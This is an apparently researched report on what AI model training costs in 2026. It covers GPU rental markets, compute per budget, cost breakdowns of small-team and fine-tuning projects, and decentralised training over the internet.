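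Shorter commitments can cost far more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave earned about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, while other companies earned between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different chips and services, but sellers have little reason to give short-term customers a good price during a shortage.

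New customers also face account limits. AWS limits how many virtual processor cores a customer can rent, and its default limit for the class of machine that includes the H100 has been zero. A new customer has to request an increase, to at least 192 cores for an eight-GPU H100 server. Runpod limits spending instead. Its default cap in 2025 was $80 an hour, enough for about 26 H100s at the reference rate, and customers could ask for a higher one.

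AWS responded to the shortage with Capacity Blocks, which let customers reserve GPU servers for fixed dates. An eight-H100 server costs $47.757 an hour, payable in advance. Under the terms AWS set in late 2024, a block can contain up to 64 servers, or 512 linked GPUs, for up to six months, and customers can book up to eight weeks ahead. They can get a block only if AWS has the servers free on the dates they want. One server for one day costs about $1,150, more than the smallest budget in this reference. The maximum of 512 GPUs would use up $1 million in less than 14 days, compared with 27 days at the reference rate.

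Self-service clusters are smaller but need less planning. When Runpod introduced its Instant Clusters in 2025, customers could link up to 64 GPUs in eight servers without talking to a salesperson. For single machines, Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises a minimum rental of one hour and a start-up time of about 90 seconds, or one to three days for a whole physical server.

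Marketplaces list many kinds of GPU but not many of each. On 14 November overfeed.news found 98 kinds on Runpod and Vast.ai, but only 15 offers for the standard workstation version of the RTX PRO 6000 and 14 for its lower-power Max-Q version. An offer can include several cards, but someone who wanted 64 RTX PRO 6000s would still have had to rent most of those available, from owners in different places and without fast links between the machines.

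A customer with up to $10,000 can usually rent as much compute as they can afford, since they need only eight GPUs in one server. The $100,000 tier in the budget table requires 64 linked GPUs, about the most that Runpod's self-service product offered. The $1 million tier requires 512 GPUs, which a customer can rent through AWS at roughly twice the reference price. The $10 million tier requires 4,096 linked GPUs for about a month, and a team would have to negotiate with a seller for those, probably months ahead and for a longer period than it needs.

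### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to a surge in demand for inference. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work through long tasks in many steps and use far more tokens than a chatbot. Image and video generators added to the demand, and newly funded AI companies also wanted GPUs.

Supply also fell short. The memory shortage that pushed up graphics card prices also affected servers, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. As a result, some cloud companies postponed or cancelled new clusters. AI laboratories also renewed their leases on old H100s, in some cases at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, so those machines did not return to the market where smaller customers rent.

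The autumn rise in H100 prices followed the same pattern. Companies that couldn't obtain enough of Nvidia's newest chips rented older ones, 정 reported. Open-weight models may also be keeping old chips useful, as Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues, because anyone can run these models on whatever hardware is cheapest.

SemiAnalysis helps clients find GPUs to rent, and Ornn needs active trading in GPU prices, so both have a commercial interest in the market. But the sold-out machines and the price increases on several separate indexes are hard to explain without a real shortage.

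### The case for a fall

By late November 2026 there were signs that the market was turning. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The cut removed the premium that small customers had been paying over companies such as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price at the time. Ornn's price for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October.

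The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that startups are quietly trying to sublet GPUs they had committed to renting. Prices may be falling for individuals too. On 3 December, 24 of the 82 offers in unitpriceindex.com's *Cloud GPU Rental* index were at least 20% below their 90-day median, though the site earns commissions and so has an incentive to find bargains.

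More supply is coming. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules also stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which should free some of that capacity for other customers.

Demand could weaken as well. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of AI tokens plunged. Businesses used more AI, but their spending on it slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users. AI companies can't keep paying more for each GPU while earning less per token unless each GPU produces far more tokens.

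There is still little evidence of a lasting fall in rental prices. Ornn's head of markets described the recent drop as a one-time dip after the new rules, and the research head of Silicon Data, another index provider, saw no effect on demand. The chief executive of one specialist cloud company estimated that the rules might free about a gigawatt of computing capacity, which he considered too little to cause a glut. The H100's rental price rose by 2.1% in the last full week of November.

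Small customers may see lower prices before large ones do. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said on 28 November that SpaceX's prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly linked clusters were becoming more expensive. Musk has an interest in presenting the price cuts as limited. If his description is accurate, all five budgets are small enough to benefit, unless a team needs tightly linked GPUs to train a single large model.

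## How much training does each budget buy?

At the reference rate of $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $1,000 buys about 5×10^20 FLOP of training, and the compute rises in proportion to the budget. The table also gives the number of H100s each budget could run for 90 days, the language model that would make the best use of the compute, and an older model that took a roughly similar amount. The older models are included for historical comparison, and a developer with the same compute in 2026 would get a much better model.

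| Budget | Training FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Best-balanced model | Past model of similar compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5×10^20 | less than one | 2 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | GPT-2 (2019), at least 2.5×10^20 |
| $10,000 | 5×10^21 | 1.5 | 6 billion, 130 billion tokens | GPT-3's 2.7-billion version (2020), 4.8×10^21 |
| $100,000 | 5×10^22 | 15 | 18 billion, 440 billion tokens | GPT-3's 13-billion version (2020), 2.3×10^22 |
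| $1 million | 5×10^23 | 154 | 56 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens | Chinchilla (2022), 5.6×10^23 |
| $10 million | 5×10^24 | 1,543 | 180 billion, 4.4 trillion tokens | PaLM (2022), 2.5×10^24 |

The GPT-3 figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and those for Google's Chinchilla and PaLM from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Training the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 3.1×10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $660,000 at the reference rate.

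The GPT-2 figure is less certain. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 28 billion tokens, which gives 2.5×10^20 FLOP for its 1.5 billion parameters. But OpenAI reportedly used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which at full speed could have done nearly ten times that much computation. Either the run was very inefficient or GPT-2 used several times more compute than estimated.

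A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study behind Chinchilla, found that the best balance was roughly 20 to 25 tokens per parameter. The model sizes above are interpolated between its estimates. Another of the study's methods gives somewhat smaller models trained on more text.

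Many developers now go far past that balance, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a larger model trained on less. *ÜberWeb* estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 21,000 per parameter, and that this took 3.7×10^23 FLOP. That much compute would cost about $780,000 at the reference rate, more than the compute for GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters.

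Spreading $1 million over 90 days instead of 27 cuts the cluster from 512 H100s to 154. The smaller cluster fits in 20 servers and is easier to find, but the team waits two months longer for its model.

### When the price or the utilisation changes

The next table shows what $1 million buys at other prices and utilisation rates. The other budgets scale in proportion.

| Price per H100-hour | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
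|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | 4.2×10^23 | 8.4×10^23 | 1.0×10^24 |
| $3 | 2.4×10^23 | 4.7×10^23 | 5.9×10^23 |
| $4 | 1.8×10^23 | 3.6×10^23 | 4.5×10^23 |

The most favourable combination buys about six times as much as the least favourable. The $1.70 price was for a one-year contract in October 2025, so the buyer would have had to spread the work over a year on about 67 GPUs. A price of $4 is plausible for someone who needs a cluster soon, since the median advertised price at specialist clouds was $3.53 in October 2026. At AWS's price of $5.97, the same budget would buy only 2.4×10^23 FLOP, even at 40% utilisation.

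Small teams have reported utilisation near both ends of the table. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on roughly 100 billion tokens took around 1,000 H100-hours, which works out at 22% utilisation. The well-tuned training program nanochat, described below, reached 50% on a similar type of GPU server.

Much of the difference comes from software settings. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found that training Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best ones they found. Choosing memory-saving options without testing them typically made training take more than twice as long as it did with the best choice. A beginner can therefore lose as much money through poor settings as through a bad rental price.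 Finding good settings took only a few hours of testing per model and machine.

### What small teams have trained

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has repeatedly reduced the cost of reproducing GPT-2. In May 2024 his llm.c program trained the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes on eight A100s for $20, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). That July, training the largest version took 24 hours on eight H100s and cost $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024).

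Karpathy then released nanochat, a program for training a small chatbot from scratch. According to Willison's *nanochat* (2025), four hours on eight H100s, costing about $100, produced a model that could hold a basic conversation, and 12 hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) reports that the time needed to beat GPT-2 had fallen to about three hours, at a cost of $73, compared with his estimate of $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. By March 2026 the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, or about $40 at the same rental price.

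The comparison uses a combined score on 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the $73 model scored 0.2585 after 4.3×10^19 FLOP of training. Because the training ran at 50% utilisation, each dollar bought about a quarter more compute than the reference rate assumes. The $73 excludes evaluation time and all the experiments that made the recipe cheap.

It also doesn't account for the risk of an unlucky run. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, seven runs of a later version with identical settings scored from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2. Someone who could afford only one run might well have missed the target.

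Khandelwal and colleagues studied what university researchers could train on the hardware they already had. Of the 50 researchers they surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Respondents could typically use about four GPUs for days at a time. Pythia-1B's developers had trained the model on 64 GPUs in three days. The team calculated that four H100s could repeat the training in eight days and two RTX 3090s in 108 days. In 2024, the H100 machine cost about $130,000 and the RTX 3090 machine about $4,000.

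They put the cost of one such run on H100s at $600. That figure spreads the hardware's price over five years of constant use and excludes electricity and salaries. Renting the same GPU-hours at the reference rate would cost $2,300. They timed a few training steps on random data and extrapolated, so their estimate assumes that nothing interrupts the run.

Image models can be cheap to train too. Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Stretching Each Dollar*, trained an image generator with 1.16 billion parameters in 2.6 days on eight H100s for $1,890. They saved most of the compute by hiding up to 75% of each image from the main network during training. The model scored 12.7 on FID, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones (lower is better), competitive with models that cost many times more. The $1,890 covers the GPUs for that run but not the team's other experiments. It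 also excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic images that made up some of the 37 million in the training set.

In 2026 a three-person team used eight H100s to train a Tamil chatbot with 2.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane, *Agaram 2.5B*, 2026). It translates between Tamil and English better than Sarvam-1, an Indian model of about 2 billion parameters trained on 80 times as much text, but its factual knowledge is poor.

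The whole Agaram project cost about $13,900, including an earlier model with 1.6 billion parameters. By the parameter formula, pretraining the two models (the initial training on text) took about 1.4×10^21 FLOP, which would cost $2,900 at the reference rate. The project also included repeated rounds of fine-tuning and about three weeks of failed attempts on rented eight-GPU machines. A machine shut down before the team had copied the final version of the first model off it, so they had to redo over 4,000 training steps. The $13,900 covers computing credits and paid services but not the team's unpaid work, which began with data collection in December 2025.

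*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports far more training for less money, at a stated cost of $6,890. The group, at Tsinghua University, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090 gaming cards, starting with 24 and later using 96. The run took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours. The model averaged 57.8 across 15 tests, between Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B (55.1) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (60.7).

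The reference rate gives $35,400 for the same 1.7×10^22 FLOP. Part of the saving is real. The group did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, so each card averaged about 207 trillion FLOP/s, nearly its entire 16-bit peak. (An H100 can use 8-bit arithmetic too, which would narrow the gap.)

The rest comes from a price of 31 cents per GPU-hour, which few private buyers could match. The group calculated this price by spreading its hardware and electricity costs over five years. An investment firm provided computing resources. At 60 cents an hour, the run would cost $13,500. Buying 96 of these cards at the November 2026 price would cost over $630,000, and the group needed a fast network and modified Nvidia drivers to make the cards work well together.

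This table compares stated costs with costs at the reference rate. The third column is H100-hours times $3 where the source gives the hours, and is otherwise converted from the estimated training FLOP.

| Run | Stated cost | At the reference rate | What the stated cost leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 level with nanochat, 8 H100s for 3 hours | $73 | $73 | Evaluation, earlier experiments, unlucky runs |
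| Image model by Sehwag and colleagues, 8 H100s for 2.6 days | $1,890 | $1,500 | Other experiments, making the synthetic images, salaries |
| Pythia-1B as timed by Khandelwal and colleagues, 4 H100s for 8 days | $600 | $2,300 | Electricity, idle hardware, interruptions, salaries |
| Two Tamil models by Kumaresan and colleagues, final pretraining on 8 H100s | $13,900 | $2,900 for pretraining alone | Unpaid work |
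| 2-billion-parameter model by Luo and colleagues, up to 96 RTX 5090s for 17.6 days | $6,890 | $35,400 | Data preparation, trial and failed runs, networking, salaries |

Larger runs also broadly fit the budget table. According to *ÜberWeb*, the data company DatologyAI used about 4.8×10^22 FLOP to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, almost exactly what the $100,000 budget buys. The $1 million budget would cover the base version of Olmo 3 7B, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that it took about 247,000 H100-hours, or $740,000 at the reference rate. The 32-billion-parameter version took 1.12 million hours, or $3.4 million.

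The table may still underestimate the cost of some of these larger runs. For SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, *ÜberWeb*'s FLOP estimate converts to $400,000, while Luo and colleagues estimate that reproducing the model would cost $719,000. Arcee, an American start-up, spent just under $20 million on Trinity Large, according to *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a 2026 report from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. At the reference rate, the final training would cost about $2.7 million. Arcee's total also covers staff and data. But the $2.7 million assumes 40% utilisation, which is probably too high for a mixture-of-experts model like Trinity Large.

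### How much of a budget reaches the final run

Developers use most of their compute outside the final training runs, on testing settings and data, restarting failed runs and trying ideas they later abandon. For Olmo 3, this work took 82% of the 8.3 million H100-hours, according to Morrison and colleagues. At the reference rate, the final runs for all versions would cost $4.5 million and the whole project $25 million, excluding the cost of generating synthetic data on a separate supercomputer.

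Smaller projects show a similar pattern. *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of a new model design, presents experiments that took about 3,700 GPU-hours and leaves out others that took another 7,000. *It's All Training* (2026) used 16,044 H100-hours to develop a method for generating synthetic training data, and only 6,145 of them went into the final dataset.

The pattern also holds for companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training of released models took about 10% of the research computing budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The error margins are wide, especially for MiniMax, where one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated total.

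A team developing something new can therefore expect to spend only about 10% to 40% of its compute budget on the final run. With a $1 million budget, that buys between 5×10^22 and 2×10^23 FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-3.

Copying a known recipe is much cheaper than developing one. Anyone can download nanochat and run the script that Karpathy developed through his experiments, and Luo and colleagues have released their data, code and settings. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not. A published recipe probably saves more than general knowledge of what other companies have done, because it also includes the small choices that developers would otherwise have to test.

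### Starting from someone else's model

Most small buyers have no reason to train a model from scratch, because they can take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change, and fine-tune it (train it further) for their own task. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the compute cost of a top model at around $10 million from scratch and $10,000 by fine-tuning.

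Several projects in early 2025 showed how cheap the last step could be. Their goal was to reproduce "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table gives any reported scores on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

| Project | Starting model | Last training step | Compute cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | Under $30 | Learned to check and revise its attempts at the puzzle |
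| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 worked solutions, 26 minutes on 16 H100s | About $21 at the reference rate | 57% on AIME, up from 27% |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 worked solutions, 19 hours on 8 H100s | About $450 | 43% on AIME |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | $7,800 | 80% on AIME |

The Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker in November 2025. Its AIME score matched that of DeepSeek's R1, a leading reasoning model from the start of that year with over 400 times as many parameters, but it was much weaker than R1 on questions that need broad scientific knowledge. The more recent QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model for mathematical proofs. Its last training stage cost $28,000, according to *AI's Never Just One Thing*, and made it generally competitive in mathematics.

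These prices cover a tiny part of the computation behind each model. *AI's Never Just One Thing* breaks down the total for VibeThinker:

| Stage | Who paid | Estimated compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| General training of Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | $410,000 |
| Further training on mathematics | Alibaba | $25,000 |
| Final training of VibeThinker | Weibo | $7,800 |

Weibo paid for less than 2% of the total. The share is much smaller for s1. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, or $7.4 million at the reference rate. Fine-tuning it to make s1 cost $21, which adds about three parts in a million. A buyer with $1,000 could not have trained even the smallest of these starting models.

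Small teams also often benefit from the compute used to train more capable models, because they train on data those models helped produce. The s1 team got its worked solutions from Google's Gemini, and Sky-T1's came from QwQ, another Alibaba model. *It's All Training* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce the first examples for its data generators, and the paper's GPU-hour total excludes that work.

Reinforcement learning can make the last step much more expensive. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has a chat version and a reasoning version. After their shared training, the chat version needed about 7,100 GPU-hours, or $21,000 at the reference rate, and the reasoning version needed 96,600, or $290,000. The answers the reasoning model generated during training averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated its parameters spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for them. Denain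 and Wu allow for utilisation as low as 1% in reinforcement learning, so a dollar may buy far fewer useful FLOP than the budget table shows.

Failed attempts also add proportionally more to the cost of this last step. For Olmo 3, development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining but more than 91% in every later stage. The final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $30,000. If development took at least 91% of the total, the full cost was over $330,000. A small team that copies a published method can avoid much of that, but one that has to find its own may need to spend many times the price of the successful run.

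Training a model from scratch is sometimes better than starting from an existing one. Kumaresan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 E4B on much of their Tamil data, and their own, smaller model translated better in both directions. Existing models can also be inefficient in languages their developers neglected. Qwen2.5 splits an average Tamil word into 9.4 tokens, compared with 1.6 for the Agaram model. Since training cost rises with the number of tokens, fine-tuning a Qwen model the same size as Agaram would cost about six times as much per Tamil word.

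## Can many owners pool their machines over the internet?

Several projects have trained a single model on GPUs that different owners pooled over the internet. The largest completed run used compute that would rent for about $1 million at the reference rate, but its participants used data-centre servers. Runs on gaming and workstation cards have been much smaller.

### Why home connections are too slow

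In ordinary training, machines exchange corrections after every step. In a home cluster of eight RTX 5090s training a 2-billion-parameter model, the machines spent 56 seconds on this exchange for every 10 seconds of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the same exchange between houses takes about 16 minutes, and the cards sit idle 99% of the time.

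Epoch AI calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 training steps, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Most internet training builds on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". One round goes like this:

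1. Every worker (a machine or a group of machines) starts with the same parameters and its own share of the text.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for many steps, 500 in the main experiment, with AdamW, a standard optimiser.
3. Each worker calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The workers average these differences into one shared update.
5. An "outer" optimiser applies that update to the shared model. It uses momentum, which means that it carries over part of the previous rounds' movement. Every worker then takes a copy of the new model and starts again.

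With k workers, shared parameters θ, and θᵢ for worker i's parameters after its local steps, steps 3 to 5 are:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

The workers exchange data once every 500 steps, so traffic falls about 500-fold. For the eight home cards, 500 steps take about 85 minutes and the exchange still takes 16 minutes, so the cards would be busy about 85% of the time.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Douillard and colleagues found little sign of this with eight workers and a 150-million-parameter model. It reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of text. But their largest model had only 400 million parameters.

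*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training more carefully, with an exchange every 30 steps. With eight copies, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion.

A 1% difference matters more than it sounds, because prediction error falls slowly as compute rises. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 nodes gives a sixfold loss of effective compute, if each doubling of the number of nodes divides it by the same factor of about 1.14.

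Nobody has tested that extrapolation. The loss could be smaller, since the penalty shrank as models grew. It could also be larger, because when Douillard and colleagues went from 8 copies to 64, they used eight times as much compute and perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Projects can also make each exchange smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Participants kept the unsent values and added them to the next round's changes. This compression made each exchange 146 times smaller. Since participants exchanged only every 30 steps, total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than in ordinary training.

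That still left each participant about 2 GB to send per round and, with 20 participants, nearly 40 GB to fetch. They typically finished in 70 seconds, which takes more than 4 gigabits per second. (Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second per node, which fits only if it applies to each of a node's eight GPUs.)

### Splitting the model instead

DiLoCo requires every worker to hold the whole model. At the usual 14 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,000 GB of memory, so nobody can join with a gaming card.

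Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, gets round this by cutting the model into pieces. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive stages, with each machine holding one stage. Text passes through the stages in turn, so machines constantly send each other intermediate results, which the system compresses about 100-fold. Machines that hold the same stage also average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, while training continues.

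### The runs so far

The table lists the main pretraining runs conducted over the internet. The FLOP figures come from the parameter formula, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which its developers measured.

| Run | Model and text | Training FLOP | Same compute at the reference rate | Participants and machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6×10^22 | $130,000 | Approved contributors, up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each |
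| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | $610,000 | Approved compute providers |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | $1 million | Open to anyone with at least 8 B200s; about 17 participants at a time, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 3.1×10^22 | $65,000 | Open to owners of certain cards; about 60 machines at a time, 330 in all, plus 44 of the company's own |
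| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion, 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 | $1,400 | The developer alone, with 48 A100s in five US data centres |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on data-centre hardware. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reports that contributors could not use their own machines and had to rent H100s through the company's platform at about $20 an hour. The model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model that used similar compute, so the poor score is probably due more to the small compute budget than to training over the internet.

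Nous Research trained **Consilience 40B** on Psyche, its network for distributed training. The company screened compute providers centrally during the test phase, according to its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which took less than a third of the compute to train, beat it on all seven of their tests.

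Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that the company could train at this size over the internet, and announces a move to smaller experiments and to fine-tuning existing models. One of the fine-tuned models was Hermes 4.3, with 36 billion parameters. Nous trained it twice from the same starting model, once conventionally and once on 24 Psyche nodes spread across data centres. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests.

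**Covenant-72B** is the strongest evidence that pooled pretraining can produce a capable model. Covenant AI trained the model on its Templar network, and it scored 67.1% on MMLU. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026) judges in the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

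Anyone could join without approval, so the organisers had to detect bad work. Software tested whether a participant's update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It penalised updates that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, because this was a sign of copying. On average, 24 participants submitted work in each round, and the system used updates from 17 of them.

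The participants earned rewards through the Bittensor blockchain, but they had to pay for their machines. A server with eight B200s rented for about $50 an hour in mid-2026, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. The number of tokens and the length of a round imply that the run lasted around 80 days. At $50 an hour, renting the machines whose work counted would have cost about $1.6 million, and renting all the machines that submitted work would have cost about $2.4 million. Renting a single cluster would probably have been cheaper.

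Of the large runs, **Pluralis-8B** came closest to using home hardware. RTX 4090s or 5090s were in 55% of the contributors' machines, and most of the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. But the typical machine had 504 GB of RAM, far more than a home computer, so many were probably servers.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing speed. Its 24 machines in the opening and closing stages provided 30% of the total, and their average speed matches that of the RTX PRO 6000. If its 20 machines in the middle stages used the same card, the company provided more than half of the total.

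The run worked well despite unreliable participants. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, and the model's prediction error stayed close to that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster. The distributed run processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster for each unit of advertised GPU speed. Pluralis says an earlier run of its own had more contributors and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs.

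Macrocosmos, another company that works on Bittensor, describes **Orion-100B** as the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. That is true, at most, by parameter count. The company stopped the run after two days because of the cost, when it had done less arithmetic than one RTX 5090 does in four months. At the speed it reached, training on 1 trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years. Even the parameter record is doubtful, since TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* mentions a 176-billion-parameter run that had reached about 140 steps.

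Orion showed that single GPUs in different places can train a very large model at about 65% of the speed they would reach side by side. Opening such a system to strangers is harder. When Macrocosmos tried this in June 2025 with a 15-billion-parameter model, the system collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks.

**Teutonic-I.** A competition on Bittensor avoided the communication problem by having participants train separately. Each downloaded the current best model, trained it further, and submitted the result. A submission that predicted text measurably better became the new starting point. The model was replaced this way 203 times between June and August 2026, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

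The final model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. Dendrite doesn't document the hardware, the total compute or the training data, so test questions in the data may have raised the score. More than 1,900 of the 2,163 challenges failed, and the training done for them was wasted.

### How far could it grow?

Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit these runs soon. INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit exchanges to reduce the data sent between machines. Sending 4-bit values and leaving out most of the small ones would in theory allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so the run would use about 64 times as much compute.

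Finding that much compute is harder. Epoch AI uses two existing networks as guides:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2×10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4 and 40 times Covenant-72B.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could perform a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

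Epoch AI estimates from these comparisons that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it doesn't expect them to catch up with frontier laboratories this decade.

Both comparisons make pooling machines for AI training look easier than it is. Folding@home gives each volunteer a separate piece of work, so an old home computer with a slow connection is still useful. The contributors' machines in Pluralis-8B ran at about 20% utilisation, and at that rate it would take nearly 60,000 RTX 5090s to match Folding@home's peak. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train AI, so that example only shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them.

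Growth also seems to have slowed. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute used in distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Covenant-72B, which was already under way by then, used only about two-thirds more compute than Consilience 40B. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B used much less.

Recruitment depends heavily on what participants must supply. Covenant-72B had fewer participants than planned, and its developers had to extend the training schedule to reach their token target. Pluralis, by contrast, allowed at most 60 outside machines at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that applied never got in. Still, a network the size of Folding@home would need about 100 times as many applicants.

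Companies with their own data centres can also use methods for training over slow links. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with a newer version of DiLoCo, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Better methods therefore won't necessarily narrow the gap between volunteers and large companies.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

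In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating answers, which machines can do independently of one another. Each machine downloads the current model, generates answers to some problems and sends back the text. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up only about 40 kilobytes. The machines that update the model still need fast links, but they can all be in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* also describes generating these answers and synthetic data as easier to run in parallel than pretraining.

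Sending out each new version of the model is the slow part. A 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format is 64 GB, which takes 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. Developers therefore let machines work with a slightly outdated version, often two to five updates old, so they can generate answers while the next version downloads.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used this method to train Alibaba's open-weight model QwQ-32B with answers from over 800 nodes. The nodes that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, partly because the system threw away groups of answers that all scored the same. The model can't learn from such groups which approach works better.

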